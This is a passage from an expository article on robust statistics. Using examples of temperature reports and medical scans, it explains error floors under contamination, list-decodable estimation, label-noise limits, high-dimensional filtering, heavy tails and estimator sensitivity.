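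d'Orsi, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Estimation for PCA and Sparse Regression with Oblivious Outliers*, proved similar results for regression in which only a few inputs matter, and for principal component analysis, which looks for a simple pattern behind a large table of numbers. For a table with n rows and n columns and a pattern made of r components, the clean share has to be at least of order √(r/n). That is about 1% for a single component in a table of 10,000 by 10,000.

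### What remains against a hostile majority

If most records are bad and can take any value, the receiver cannot count on a single answer, but it can narrow the possibilities. Suppose the attacker with 9,000 reports divides them into nine groups of 1,000, each centred on a different false temperature with the same scatter as the good reports. The receiver sees ten clusters of the same size and scatter, one of which is genuine.

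*List-decodable* estimation returns a short list of candidates, at least one of which is close to the truth. *List-Decodable Mean Estimation via Iterative Multi-Filtering* (2020) credits a 2017 paper by Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant with the first algorithm for estimating means this way. If a share α of the records is good, with limited variance in every direction, the list has on the order of 1/α entries. One of them is within roughly 1/√α standard deviations of the true mean, or about three standard deviations when α = 0.1.

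*High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Chen, Compton and colleagues, 2025) explains why so few entries suffice when the good records follow a bell curve. A candidate is plausible only if a share α of all the records forms a complete bell curve around it. If the candidates are far enough apart, at least half of each curve lies closer to its own candidate than to any other. Each candidate then uses up at least α/2 of the data, so there can be at most 2/α candidates, or 20 in the lake example.

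Greater accuracy requires a much longer list. Chen and colleagues show that to get within δ standard deviations of the truth, the list must have about exp(c · log²(1/α)/δ²) entries, where c is a constant. Halving the permitted error quadruples the exponent.

The receiver cannot identify the right entry by analyzing the same reports further, because the attacker made the clusters alike. It needs evidence from elsewhere, though possibly not much. If the clusters are ten degrees apart, one reading from a thermometer it trusts will show which is right. In general, Chen and colleagues find that choosing from a list of L candidates requires on the order of (log L)/δ² trusted records. When there are many dimensions, that can be far too few to estimate the mean from the trusted records alone.

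*List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* (2020) suggests crowdsourcing as an application, since most respondents there may be "unreliable or malicious". The guarantee is the same for both kinds of respondent, but the lists of candidate means may look different. Careless respondents who err independently seldom produce convincing rival clusters, although nine faulty calibration files could produce them without malice.

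### Harm below the breakdown point

An estimator can give a harmful answer even when the share of bad data is below its breakdown point. With 4,999 of the 10,000 reports far too warm, the median lies among the warmest good reports, typically about 3.5 degrees above the truth. The median has not broken down by the definition, but an error that large could mislead someone deciding whether the water is warm enough to swim in. At smaller shares of bad data, the size of the error depends on how the bad records behave as well as how many there are.

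A high breakdown point also tends to make an estimator less accurate on clean data. When the data follow a bell curve, the median's typical error is about 1.25 times that of the mean. Huber thought that uncritically insisting on a breakdown point near 50% was as foolish as uncritically using a method with one below 5%.

Whether an answer survives bad data depends on the share of bad records among those used to produce it. Suppose the 10,000 reports came from 1,000 stretches of shore, ten from each, and the receiver took a separate median for every stretch. Five bad reports from one stretch, or 0.05% of the total, could then make the estimate for that stretch worthless. The outdated code book at the only hospital that treats a disease and the stored note about "last year" do damage in the same way.

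## Why random errors average out and planted errors leave a bias

How far bad records shift an estimate depends largely on whether their errors point in the same direction. Suppose the 1,000 bad lake reports come from very imprecise thermometers. Their readings centre on the true temperature but have a standard deviation of 10 degrees, compared with 1 degree for the 9,000 good reports.

### Errors that cancel

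When errors are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add. The good reports contribute 9,000 × 1² to the variance of the sum and the bad ones contribute 1,000 × 10², for a total of 109,000. The standard deviation of the sum is √109,000, or about 330 degrees. The average is the sum divided by 10,000, so its standard deviation is about 0.033 degrees. The standard deviation of an estimate is called its *standard error*.

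The median has a standard error of only about 0.014 degrees. For large samples the formula is 1/(2f√n), where n is the number of reports and f is the share of reports per degree at the centre. Here f = 0.9 × 0.399 + 0.1 × 0.040 = 0.363. The poor thermometers barely affect the median because most of their readings land far from the centre, about equally many on each side. Both standard errors shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so both estimators are consistent. With a million reports, a tenth of them still bad, the standard error would be 0.0033 degrees for the mean and 0.0014 degrees for the median.

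Averaging out depends on the errors being independent. Suppose the 1,000 poor thermometers all load the same calibration file, whose offset is a single random draw with a standard deviation of 10 degrees. The offset was as likely to be cold as warm, and each bad report is about as inaccurate as before. But the average now typically misses by about a degree, thirty times as much as with independent errors, and adding more thermometers with the same file would not reduce that error.

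*Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (Kotekal and Gao, 2024) describes a similar problem in studies that run thousands of statistical tests at once, for instance on genetic variants. In its simplest example, a test where there is no real effect produces the score √ρ·W + √(1 − ρ)·Z, where W is a random number shared by all the tests, Z is drawn separately for each test, and ρ is the correlation between any two scores. Each score follows a standard normal distribution, but the shared term shifts all of them by √ρ·W. A correlation of 0.01 is hard to notice in any one pair, but it typically shifts all the scores by 0.1 standard deviations, however many there are.

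### Errors that add up

If the bad tenth of the reports come from the calibration file that makes readings three degrees too warm, with the usual scatter, they raise the average by 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 degrees, whether there are 10,000 reports or 10 billion. An attacker who sends larger values can move the average without limit.

The median moves much less. If all the bad reports are warmer than the median, the 5,000 reports below it are all good, and they make up 55.6% of the 9,000 good reports. In a bell curve, 55.6% of draws lie below a point 0.14 standard deviations above the centre. The median is therefore about 0.14 degrees too warm, however high the bad reports are. This bias is already about ten times the median's random error, and more reports do not reduce it as long as a tenth of them are bad.

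The faulty file produces a bias of 0.139 degrees, just under the maximum of 0.140, because a few of its readings fall below the median by chance. An attacker trying to shift the median could add only another thousandth of a degree.

Klooster and Nielsen (2025), in *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination*, found the same effect in simulations. They drew 80% of each sample from a normal distribution and put the other 20% at a single value above all the good ones. By the same reasoning as for the lake, the median should be 0.319 standard deviations too high. Across 100,000 repetitions, the average bias was 0.315 for samples of 25, 0.317 for 100 and 0.318 for 400.

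### The error floor

If the bad reports can follow any distribution, no estimator can guarantee a smaller error than the median's 0.14 degrees. The proof constructs two lakes that produce the same data.

Suppose the lake is at either 15.00 or 15.28 degrees, and we plot the bell curve of 9,000 good reports for each temperature on the same axes. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.111, so on the warm side the warmer curve exceeds the cooler one by an area of 0.111 × 9,000 ≈ 1,000 reports. The cooler curve exceeds the warmer one by the same area on the cold side.

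If the lake is at 15.00, an adversary can distribute its 1,000 reports to fill the extra area under the warmer curve. If the lake is at 15.28, it can fill the extra area under the cooler curve. In both cases the receiver gets 10,000 reports whose distribution follows the combined outline of the two curves. The receiver can't tell from the data which temperature is right, and any answer is at least 0.14 degrees away from one of them. A larger sample would only show the same outline more precisely.

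In general, let P₁ and P₂ be the clean distributions under two candidate truths. An adversary can find contaminating distributions E₁ and E₂ such that

(1 − ε)P₁ + εE₁ = (1 − ε)P₂ + εE₂

exactly when the total variation distance between P₁ and P₂ is at most ε/(1 − ε). With ε = 0.1, that limit is 0.111. The resulting *error floor*, an error that no amount of further data contaminated at the same rate can remove, is half the distance between the furthest pair of candidates within the limit. For normal data it is 0.013 standard deviations at 1% contamination, 0.066 at 5%, 0.14 at 10%, 0.32 at 20% and 0.97 at 40%. The median's largest possible bias equals the floor at each of these rates.

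Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*, prove a version of this argument that covers many other estimation problems. For the mean of normal data with standard deviation 1, the worst-case squared error is of the order of 1/n or ε², whichever is larger, where n is the number of records and ε is the share that are bad. Bad records therefore add little error while there are no more than about √n of them, or 100 in 10,000. Beyond that, ε² is the larger term. They conclude that for the mean, as for most of the problems they study, consistent estimation is possible only if the share of bad records shrinks to zero as n grows.

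Discarding extreme values would not help the receiver. If the lake is at 15.00 degrees, the adversary's reports average only 1.4 degrees too warm, and few of them would look odd among 9,000 readings with a standard deviation of 1 degree.

The same reports can also arise without an adversary. Suppose 1,000 of the thermometers have power-saving firmware designed to warn of warm water. The firmware transmits nothing when a reading is cool, and the warmer the reading, the more likely it is to transmit. With the right probabilities, these devices would produce exactly the reports that the adversary invents. Every reading would be genuine, but a receiver that did not know about the firmware would still face the same floor.

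### Ignoring distant records

Klooster and Nielsen compared several estimators, some of which avoid the median's bias when the bad records are far enough away. The Huber estimator minimises the total Huber loss, which limits a distant record's influence but never removes it. Its bias was about 0.41 at every sample size, and they prove that both it and the median are inconsistent when the bad records all lie beyond the good ones on one side. The Tukey estimator uses a penalty that stops growing beyond a certain distance, so very distant records have no influence. Least trimmed squares starts from an assumed number of good records, finds the tightest group of that size and averages it.

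When the bad records were three standard deviations above the largest good one, the bias of the Tukey estimator fell from 0.011 in samples of 25 to 0.000 in samples of 400. Least trimmed squares had negligible bias throughout. These results are compatible with the error floor. Klooster and Nielsen prove that the Tukey estimator is consistent if even the least extreme bad record moves ever further from the good ones as the sample grows. The adversary in the two-lakes argument breaks that condition by mixing its reports in with the good ones.

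The Tukey estimator was already inaccurate when the gap was only one standard deviation. It relies on an estimate of how widely the good records scatter, and bad records make the usual robust estimates too large, so it treats some bad records as ordinary ones. With the scatter estimated from the data, its bias was 0.505 in samples of 400 and still 0.386 in samples of 6,400, which is worse than the median. Least trimmed squares stayed accurate here too, even when it estimated the number of good records, but the bad records were still separate from the good ones.

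### Wrong centres with the right scatter

Mean-shift contamination lies between these cases. An adversary may still centre every bad report on the warm side, but bad reports must scatter like good ones, and that requirement alone removes the floor for normal data. In the two-lakes argument, all the adversary's reports must lie on one side of 15.14 degrees, so their distribution needs a sharp edge, which thermometers with ordinary scatter cannot produce.

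*Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2025) explains the idea as undoing a blur. Without scatter, all the good reports would equal the true temperature, forming a spike that contains more than half the data, and the bad reports would fall elsewhere. Scatter blurs all the reports in the same way. A receiver that knows the blur and has unlimited data can reverse it and find the spike.

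The method uses Fourier analysis. Wrap the temperature scale around a circle of radius 1, so that one full turn corresponds to L degrees. Each report x becomes a point on the circle, and the average position of the points is an arrow from the centre. Written with complex numbers and the frequency ω = 1/L, the arrow is the average of e^(2πiωx). Its long-run value, as a function of ω, is the *characteristic function* of the distribution. Scatter multiplies the arrow by a known factor, which for a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 is e^(−2π²ω²). Because good and bad reports scatter alike, dividing by this factor removes the scatter from all of them at once. What remains is

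(1 − ε)e^(2πiωμ) + εB(ω),

where μ is the true mean and B(ω), the contribution of the false centres, is an arrow no longer than 1.

To test a candidate temperature m, the receiver subtracts (1 − ε)e^(2πiωm). If m is correct, the remainder has length at most ε at every frequency. If m is wrong by r degrees, the receiver can choose the frequency ω = 1/(2r), which puts m and μ on opposite sides of the circle. The remainder then has length at least 2(1 − ε) − ε = 2 − 3ε, which is more than ε whenever ε is below one half. With ε = 0.1, the remainder is at least 1.7 for a wrong candidate and at most 0.1 for the correct one, so a wrong candidate is easy to reject once the scatter is gone.

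But removing the scatter takes a lot of data. Detecting a small error requires a high frequency, at which the scatter spreads the reports almost evenly around the circle and the arrow nearly vanishes. Removing the scatter then means dividing by a tiny factor, which also magnifies the random variation in the sample. In their 2026 paper, Diakonikolas and colleagues show that for normal data, the number of reports needed to reach an error r grows exponentially in (ε/r)², where ε is the contamination fraction. (The paper writes α for the contamination fraction and ε for the error.) Halving the permitted error roughly raises that number to its fourth power, so a task that needs 1,000 reports would need about a trillion.

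Kotekal and Gao had already found the best possible rate for normally distributed data. With k bad reports out of n, where k is between √n and n/4, the error is of the order of (k/n)/√(log(ek²/n)), compared with k/n in Huber's model. Ignoring constant factors, at 10% contamination this gives 0.042 standard deviations for 10,000 reports and 0.024 for a billion, so the gain over the median can be modest in practice. The error can still approach zero as n grows, as long as good reports outnumber bad ones by a margin that grows faster than √n.

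This rate applies to the most harmful arrangement of false centres. If the receiver knew that one faulty file was responsible, it could fit two bell curves to the data and take the centre of the larger one. This method would be far more accurate, but it requires knowing how the fault behaves.

The number of reports needed also depends on the shape of the scatter. Diakonikolas and colleagues found that far fewer are needed when the distribution has sharp features, which are easier to recover from a blur. For the Laplace distribution, which has a pointed peak, on the order of ε²/r⁴ reports are enough, up to logarithmic factors. For scatter spread evenly over an interval with sharp ends, the order is 1/r.

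They also found distributions for which consistency is impossible. If a distribution's characteristic function is zero above some frequency, the scatter erases all finer detail, and the adversary can make the data from two nearby true values match at the remaining frequencies. One example is the density proportional to (sin(πx)/(πx))², which has a central hump and ever smaller ripples on both sides. Its characteristic function is zero above frequency 1, so no estimator can guarantee an error below ε, even though the bad reports have the same scatter as the good ones.

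The method also depends on knowing the scatter. Unknown scatter does not pose the same difficulty here as it does for Klooster and Nielsen, because Kotekal and Gao can estimate the standard deviation if the data are normal. For other distributions, the receiver needs either the distribution's formula or a set of clean readings, which it could get by testing some thermometers in a bath of known temperature.

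An intruder who can change the thermometers' offsets but not their scatter is therefore hostile and yet leaves no error floor if the scatter is normal. The warning devices are innocent and do leave one. (For many quantities at once, the 2025 paper by Diakonikolas and colleagues gives the first efficient algorithm for mean shifts.)

### The same limits for labels

Learning from labelled examples has similar limits. Under random classification noise, each label is flipped independently with probability η (eta), so a rule that is wrong on a share e of cases disagrees with a share η + (1 − 2η)e of the noisy labels. With η = 0.1, the correct rule disagrees with 10% of the labels, and a rule that is wrong on 5% of cases disagrees with 14%. The correct rule disagrees least whenever η is below one half, and enough data will reveal even a small difference. Blanc and colleagues note that many practical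 algorithms can be adapted to reach any desired accuracy under this noise, as long as η is not too close to one half.

Malicious noise, in which the adversary invents a share η of the examples, does limit how accurate a learner can be. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li proved that, for almost any interesting set of possible rules, no learner can guarantee an error below η/(1 − η), which is 11% at η = 0.1. Their proof, like the one for the lake, constructs two situations that produce the same data.

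A simplified version uses 10,000 scans, of which 9,000 are clean. Suppose 1,000 of the clean scans show a pattern that is either a disease or harmless, and carry the correct label. The adversary uses its 1,000 examples to submit the same pattern with the opposite label. The learner receives 1,000 labels each way, with nothing to show which are true. A *deterministic* rule, which always gives the same answer to the same input, must choose one label for the pattern. If that label is wrong, the rule will misclassify every future scan with the pattern, or about 11% of future scans (1,000/9,000). This is the same fraction, ε/(1 − ε), as in the lake example, because the adversary again uses a tenth of the data to make two possible truths look the same.

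Nasty noise lets the adversary choose which examples to corrupt, which raises the error floor for deterministic rules to 2η, or 20%. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) credits this result to Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz. If the disputed pattern appears in 2,000 of 10,000 clean scans, the adversary can change 1,000 of their labels, which again leaves 1,000 each way. Each change removes a correct label and adds a wrong one, so the adversary can create a tie over twice as many cases as it corrupts. This attack changes only labels, so the same limit holds for adversarial label noise.

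A rule that may answer at random can do better. If it labels the disputed pattern as disease half the time, it is wrong in half of those cases whichever label is true. Blanc found the lowest possible error for such rules in each model, which settled questions open since 1999 and 2002. The table gives the limits at η = 0.1 with unlimited data.

| Noise | Deterministic rule | Randomised rule |
|---|---|---|
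| Random classification noise | No floor | No floor |
| Malicious noise | 11% | 5.6% |
| Adversarial label noise | 20% | 10% |
| Nasty noise | 20% | 15%, or 10% if the learner knows how common each kind of input is |

A clean sample of unlabelled inputs is enough to achieve the lower figure for nasty noise. Blanc also shows that the advantage of randomised rules comes from inputs that occur very often, such as the disputed pattern. If no single input is common, a deterministic rule can do about as well.

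Even random flips can leave a floor on a learner's error if it sees only one kind of example. Suppose a system learns a disease only from scans filed under it, and clerks have misfiled up to a tenth of them at random. An unusual pattern in a tenth of the file could be a rare form of the disease or a healthy pattern filed there by mistake. Examples of healthy scans would help the system distinguish the two. Kearns and Li prove that without such examples the floor is again η/(1 − η) if the learner knows only an upper limit on the error rate.

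Despite the name of their model, Kearns and Li had accidents in mind as well as attacks. They mention an occasionally faulty teacher, unreliable communication equipment and hardware errors. They say a stronger version of the model fits equipment that fails repeatedly for a short time. They also argue that it is hard to justify assuming errors in real computing systems will have a convenient form.

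The outdated code book can cause as much error as a nasty adversary. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 pooled scans show a disease, and half of those 2,000 come from a hospital that uses the old code and half from one that uses the new code. Only a tenth of the labels are wrong, but the learner again receives 1,000 examples labeled each way, and a deterministic rule that picks the wrong code will mislabel a fifth of future scans. Choosing correctly requires knowing which code is current, which can't be determined from the scans and their labels.

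## Estimating a mean in many dimensions when some data are hostile

Most records that AI systems share contain many numbers. A model update may hold millions, and a language model represents text as an *embedding*, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each number in a record is a *coordinate*, and the number of coordinates is the *dimension*, d. The mean of such records is the list of the averages of each coordinate.

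Suppose each report on the lake is now a map giving the temperature at d = 10,000 places, and n = 1,000,000 systems each send one. The 900,000 good maps are correct apart from independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 degree at each place. The other 100,000 are bad, so ε is still 0.1. The error of an estimated map is its straight-line distance from the true map, which is the square root of the sum of the squared errors at all the places. If all n maps were good, the error of their average would be about √(d/n), or 0.1.

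### Why one-dimensional remedies fail

The receiver could take the median at each place separately. Bad reports can push each median off by 0.14 degrees, the one-dimensional error floor, and an attacker can do this at all 10,000 places at once. The total error is then √(10,000 × 0.14²), or 14 degrees. In general, the error is of order ε√d, so it grows with the dimension d even if the share of bad data ε stays the same.

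Removing the most distant reports does not help much either. A good map is about 100 away from the truth, because its 10,000 squared errors average 1 and so add up to about 10,000. Nearly all good maps are between 97 and 103 away. An attacker's maps that are exactly one degree too warm everywhere are 100 away, in the middle of that range, and they move the mean by 10. The median at each place does even worse and is off by 14, while the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports, is off by about 11. Identical maps would be easy to spot, but the attacker could make each one half a degree too warm and add random scatter to make up the rest of the distance. The mean would still move by 5.

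Accidental errors can be just as hard to detect. A calibration file that makes every reading three degrees too warm puts a map about 316 from the truth, so a distance check would catch it. If the file adds only a tenth of a degree, the distance is about 100.5, which is normal for a good map. But if a tenth of the systems use that file, they move the mean by 1, which is ten times the error with clean data.

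The Tukey median avoids errors that grow with dimension. It requires the estimate to be roughly central in every *direction*, meaning every weighted combination of the coordinates, and for normal data its error is of order ε. But there are infinitely many directions, and no known method computes the median efficiently in general. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) describes a related method that checks a finite set of directions, but the number of directions it needs grows exponentially with d.

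For decades, researchers had to choose between fast estimators with large errors and accurate ones that were too slow to run. In 2016, two groups published methods that were both fast and accurate. The error of Lai, Rao and Vempala's method grew only very slowly with dimension, and *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) removed the dependence on dimension. The second group then tried to develop estimators that people could use on real data in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017).

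### How bad records give themselves away

The new methods do not try to find every bad record. Suppose the attacker's 100,000 maps are each 100 away from the truth, but in independent random directions. Their errors largely cancel, and together they move the mean by only about 0.03. These maps may be impossible to tell from good ones, but they do too little harm to need removing. To move the mean far without being obvious outliers, many bad records must err in roughly the same direction, which Diakonikolas and Kane call a "conspiracy" of outliers.

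Agreement of this kind increases the variance in that direction. If a share ε of the records moves the mean by δ, those records must lie δ/ε away from the truth on average, measured along the direction of the move. They therefore add roughly

ε × (δ/ε)² = δ²/ε

to the variance. With ε = 0.1, moving the mean by 1 adds about 10 to a variance that should be about 1. Moving it by 0.1 adds only 0.1, which is easy to miss, but that shift does little harm.

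The average of all 10,000 readings on a good map has a standard deviation of only 0.01 degrees. The calibration file that adds a tenth of a degree shifts this average by ten standard deviations, so the direction that corresponds to the average separates the faulty maps almost perfectly from the good ones. The receiver does not know in advance which direction to check, since an attacker could make some places warmer and others cooler in any pattern. It can find the right one by looking for the direction of largest variance.

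### The filter

A *filter* repeatedly removes or down-weights the records responsible for suspiciously large variance. In its basic form it works as follows:

1. Compute the mean of the records and their *covariance*, a table of how much each coordinate varies and how each pair of coordinates varies together.
2. Find the direction in which the records vary most. In linear algebra this is the top eigenvector of the covariance table, and the variance in that direction is the top eigenvalue.
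3. If that variance is no larger than clean data allow, stop and return the mean.
4. Otherwise, give each record a score equal to its squared distance from the mean along that direction. Remove high-scoring records, or reduce their weight, and go back to step 1.

With the slightly warm calibration file, the largest variance is about 10, in the direction that weights all places equally. Along this direction, the faulty maps pull the overall mean 1 unit away from the centre of the good maps and lie 9 units beyond it. The average score is about 82 for a faulty map and 2 for a good one. After a few rounds, too few faulty maps remain to push the variance over the limit.

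Diakonikolas and Kane describe several ways to carry out step 4. In one, the filter considers only the fraction ε of records with the highest scores and removes each of these with probability proportional to its score. A simple way to do this is to pick a random cutoff between zero and the highest score and remove those above it. The filter can instead reduce each record's weight, which avoids randomness but may take many more rounds. In tests on poisoned real data, the random version typically needed only a few rounds.

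### Why the filter loses little good data

The filter works if the good records have a property called *stability*. A set of records is (ε, δ)-stable if, in every direction and after deleting any share ε of the set, the mean of the rest is within δ of the true mean and their variance around the true mean is within δ²/ε of 1. This condition assumes nothing about the bad records.

For a bell curve with variance 1 and ε = 0.1, a δ of about 0.2 is enough. Deleting the highest tenth of the values moves the mean by about 0.2. Deleting the tenth furthest from the centre lowers the variance to about 0.62, a change of 0.38, which is within the limit of δ²/ε = 0.4. With a slightly larger δ, a random sample of at least some constant multiple of d/ε² records satisfies the condition in every direction at once with high probability. For the temperature maps, d/ε² is one million.

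The part of the condition about means is enough to show what is possible in principle. Zhu and colleagues call a distribution *resilient* if deleting any small share of it moves its mean by at most some amount ρ. If two resilient distributions are close enough for an adversary to make one look like the other, deleting a small share from each can leave the same remainder. The mean of that remainder is within ρ of both original means, so these are at most 2ρ apart, which limits the error in the estimated mean from confusing the two distributions.

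The receiver can compute the variance of the records it holds. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that if this variance is at most 1 + λ in every direction, the mean of the corrupted records is within a constant multiple of δ + √(ελ) of the truth. Passing the test in step 3 therefore certifies that the records' mean is accurate, regardless of who made them or how many bad ones remain.

If the records fail the variance check, the good ones cannot be the main cause, because stability limits how much variance any small group of them can contribute. Diakonikolas and Kane show that the bad records then hold at least half of the total score. The filter removes records with probability proportional to their scores, so on average it removes at least as many bad records as good ones. Bad records make up only a share ε of the data, so the filter runs out of them before it removes many good ones.

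In the random version, the amount of good data lost depends on luck. The proof shows that, with probability at least two thirds, the share of good records missing, including those the adversary replaced at the start, never exceeds 6ε. At ε = 0.1 that would allow the loss of 60% of the good data, so the bound is informative only for small ε. The calibration example shows that the actual loss can be far smaller. Deciding on each record independently makes a bad run much less likely.

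### What the filter guarantees

The size of the error depends on what the receiver knows about clean data. Leaving out constant factors, the two main guarantees against an adaptive adversary are:

| Clean data | Error | Records needed | Error at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tails no heavier than a bell curve's, known covariance (scaled to variance 1 in every direction) | ε√log(1/ε) | d/ε² | 0.15 |
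| Variance at most σ² in every direction, otherwise unknown | σ√ε | d/ε, up to logarithmic factors | 0.32σ |

Estimating more coordinates requires more records, but neither error floor grows with the dimension.

Both errors are the best possible for their kind of data, up to constant factors. To see where √ε comes from, suppose 1% of an agent's jobs run 10 standard deviations longer than the rest. They raise the true mean by 0.1 standard deviations, which is √0.01. If an adversary deletes those jobs, the receiver can't know they existed. When the tails are lighter, the rarest records affect the mean less, so deleting them does less harm.

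If the clean data are exactly normal, an error of order ε is possible in principle. Diakonikolas and Kane cite an efficient algorithm that achieves this error when the adversary can only add records. There is evidence that no efficient algorithm can beat an error of order ε√log(1/ε) against an adaptive adversary. The evidence is a proof covering a broad class of algorithms that use the data only through averages.

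Needing to know the covariance is a serious restriction, because a receiver that does not know how much good maps vary in some direction cannot tell whether extra variance there comes from a fault or from the lake. Oliveira, Rico and Thompson (2026), in *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation*, studied four methods that adjust the weights of records step by step. When the covariance is known, or when the variance is the same unknown number in all directions, these methods reach the best possible error even if the heaviness of the tails is unknown. For other unknown covariances, their guaranteed error is only of order √ε, even if the tails are light. Earlier results suggest that no fast algorithm can do better unless the number of records grows with the square of the dimension.

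These methods also stop working before half the data are bad. Oliveira and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the share of weight that the method may remove is below one third, and that share must slightly exceed the share of bad records. They saw the same threshold in their experiments. Above it, according to earlier work they cite, a method of this kind can settle on weights arbitrarily far from the best ones.

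Computing time is less of an obstacle. The full covariance table for 10,000 coordinates has 100 million entries, but an algorithm can find the direction of largest variance without building it. The algorithm starts with a random direction and improves it through repeated passes over the data. The fastest method that Oliveira and colleagues describe takes n × d steps in total, up to logarithmic factors, which is roughly the time needed to read the records.

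A shortage of records can be a bigger problem in practice. With 10,000 clean maps instead of a million, chance alone would produce a direction with a variance of about 4, and a filter set for a variance of 1 would start to discard good data. Anderson and Phillips (2025), in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, tested many estimators under such conditions, on artificial data and on embeddings from language and image models. They added a term of √(d/n) to the limit on the variance. Several methods then came close to the mean of the good records alone, even with very few records. Even with the correction, the best performer lost its advantage when the good data were far from normal, and bad data that included deletions caused an error that was hard for any method to avoid.

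### What the filter removes

The filter does not identify who is malicious, and it can remove even honest records that contain no faults. If 2% of the systems measure a bay that really is warmer than the other systems' maps show, their reports will agree with one another and differ from the rest, so the filter may discard them. It could also discard the model update from a hospital with unusual patients.

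The filter limits the influence of the bad records on the mean. It leaves harmless poison in the data, such as maps that an attacker has corrupted in random directions, because these do not raise the variance much in any one direction. Some harmful poison also stays, as long as its combined effect is below the limit.

The guarantee would still hold if about half of the records the method removed were good, so a list of those records is poor evidence against the systems that sent them. The method also doesn't certify that the records it keeps are clean.

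### Heavy tails and hostile data

If the filter works the same way whether an error is honest or deliberate, a receiver could treat every error as hostile. This may be wasteful, depending on the errors the receiver faces. Heavy-tailed data are a good test because they contain extreme values even when nobody has poisoned them.

With heavy tails, the plain mean has a small error on average but is occasionally far off. Suppose the receiver has 10,000 one-dimensional records with variance 1 and wants an error bound that fails with probability at most δ, set to one in a million. (This δ is unrelated to the one in the definition of stability.) If the receiver knows only the variance, the best general guarantee for the plain mean is an error of about √(1/(nδ)), which is 10. Better estimators achieve about √(1/n) + √(log(1/δ)/n), or 0.05 before constant factors.

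Cherapanamjeri and Lee (2024), in *Heavy-tailed Contamination is Easier than Adversarial Contamination*, compare this with the best error against an adaptive adversary. In any number of dimensions, with Σ as the covariance, Tr(Σ) as the sum of the variances of all coordinates, and ‖Σ‖ as the largest variance in any direction, the two errors are, up to constants:

heavy tails: √(Tr(Σ)/n) + √(‖Σ‖ · log(1/δ)/n)

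adversary: √(Tr(Σ)/n) + √(‖Σ‖ · ε)

The formulas match if ε = log(1/δ)/n. In the example, log(1/δ) is about 14, so guarding against a one-in-a-million accident is like guarding against an adversary who controls 14 of the 10,000 records. The rough reason is that chance can also put a batch of extreme records into a sample, but each additional record makes the accident less likely by some factor, so an accident with probability δ can involve only about log(1/δ) of them.

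More generally, Cherapanamjeri and Lee prove that if an estimator makes no random choices and gives an acceptable answer at least 90% of the time when an adversary changes a share ε of the n records, then it fails on clean data, heavy-tailed or not, with a probability of at most about 2e^(−ε²n). For ε = 0.1 and n = 10,000, that is less than one in 10⁴².

The proof doesn't depend on the details of how the estimator works. Call a sample "safe" if the estimator gives an acceptable answer on it and on every list that differs from it in at most εn records. By assumption, at least 90% of random samples are safe. By a standard theorem about independent draws, if a set contains 90% of all samples, almost every other sample differs from some member of the set in only a few records. So nearly all samples are within εn records of a safe one, and the estimator gives an acceptable answer on them too.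 This conclusion may not hold for an estimator that makes random choices, because it could be designed to fail at random 5% of the time.

The result holds for any estimation problem with independent draws, including linear regression and covariance estimation. Its weakness is that "acceptable" means the error allowed when a share ε of the data is hostile. On clean data, an estimator built to withstand 10% bad data is extremely likely to stay within that error, but the error may not be small. A more practical result for the mean comes from *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability* (2020), which shows that the ordinary filter comes close to the best possible error on heavy-tailed data at a wide range of failure probabilities.

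An estimator can be as good as possible for heavy-tailed data and still be useless against an adversary. Cherapanamjeri and Lee construct one by taking a sound estimate and shifting it by an amount that depends on how widely the extreme records are spread. In honest heavy-tailed data, more extreme values are rarer, which keeps the shift small. But an adversary can make the shift arbitrarily large by placing a tenth of the records far enough away.

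A receiver that cleans hostile data before using a method designed for heavy tails must remove nearly all of the adversary's effect in the cleaning step. To be safe with every such method against an adversary who controls 10% of the records, cleaning must produce data in which at least 99% of the records together have an accurate mean and a small variance. A receiver that can't tell whether its data are heavy-tailed or hostile is therefore safer assuming an adversary.

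### How far an estimate has to move

Besides accuracy, we can measure the effect of bad data by how far the estimate moves when someone changes a share η of a clean sample. *Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity* (Iverson, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) calls this distance *empirical sensitivity*. It can differ from the estimate's error. For example, the median of one-dimensional data typically misses the truth by an amount of order 1/√n, but changing one record moves it only by an amount of order 1/n.

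In the mildest case, fresh clean records replace a random share η of the sample. The mean still moves by √(2ηd/n), because the new records have different random errors. Replacing a tenth of the million maps this way would move the mean by about 0.045. Replacing the same share of a larger sample would move it less.

An adaptive adversary can do more. For normal data, Iverson and colleagues prove that every estimator with the best possible accuracy on clean data must sometimes move by at least an amount of order

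η + √(ηd/n).

The added η does not shrink as the sample grows, because an adversary who changes a share η of the records can make data with one mean look like data whose mean is about η away. An estimator that is accurate on the second kind of data will then return the second mean, even though the first is correct.

This extra term can arise without an adversary who sees the data. When at most about √n records are bad, the proof shifts a random group of records by the same amount, as a faulty calibration file would.

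Iverson and colleagues also describe an estimator that nearly matches this lower limit. On clean normal data it returns exactly the plain mean, with high probability, so preparing for an attack does not reduce accuracy when no attack comes. But nobody knows how to compute it efficiently. The efficient version has a sensitivity of order η + √(η√(d/n)), up to logarithmic factors. For the maps with η = 0.1, that is 0.2 compared with 0.13, before constants. Whether a fast algorithm can match the slower estimator's sensitivity is an open question.

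### What caution costs on clean data

Like the median, other common robust methods lose some accuracy when the data are clean. *A Simple Robust Procedure in Instrumental Variables Regression* (2026) explains this loss for a method that removes outliers from a type of regression used to estimate cause and effect. The method sometimes flags good records by mistake, so its estimates vary more than those of the ordinary regression. A more lenient cutoff reduces the loss but lets more bad records through.

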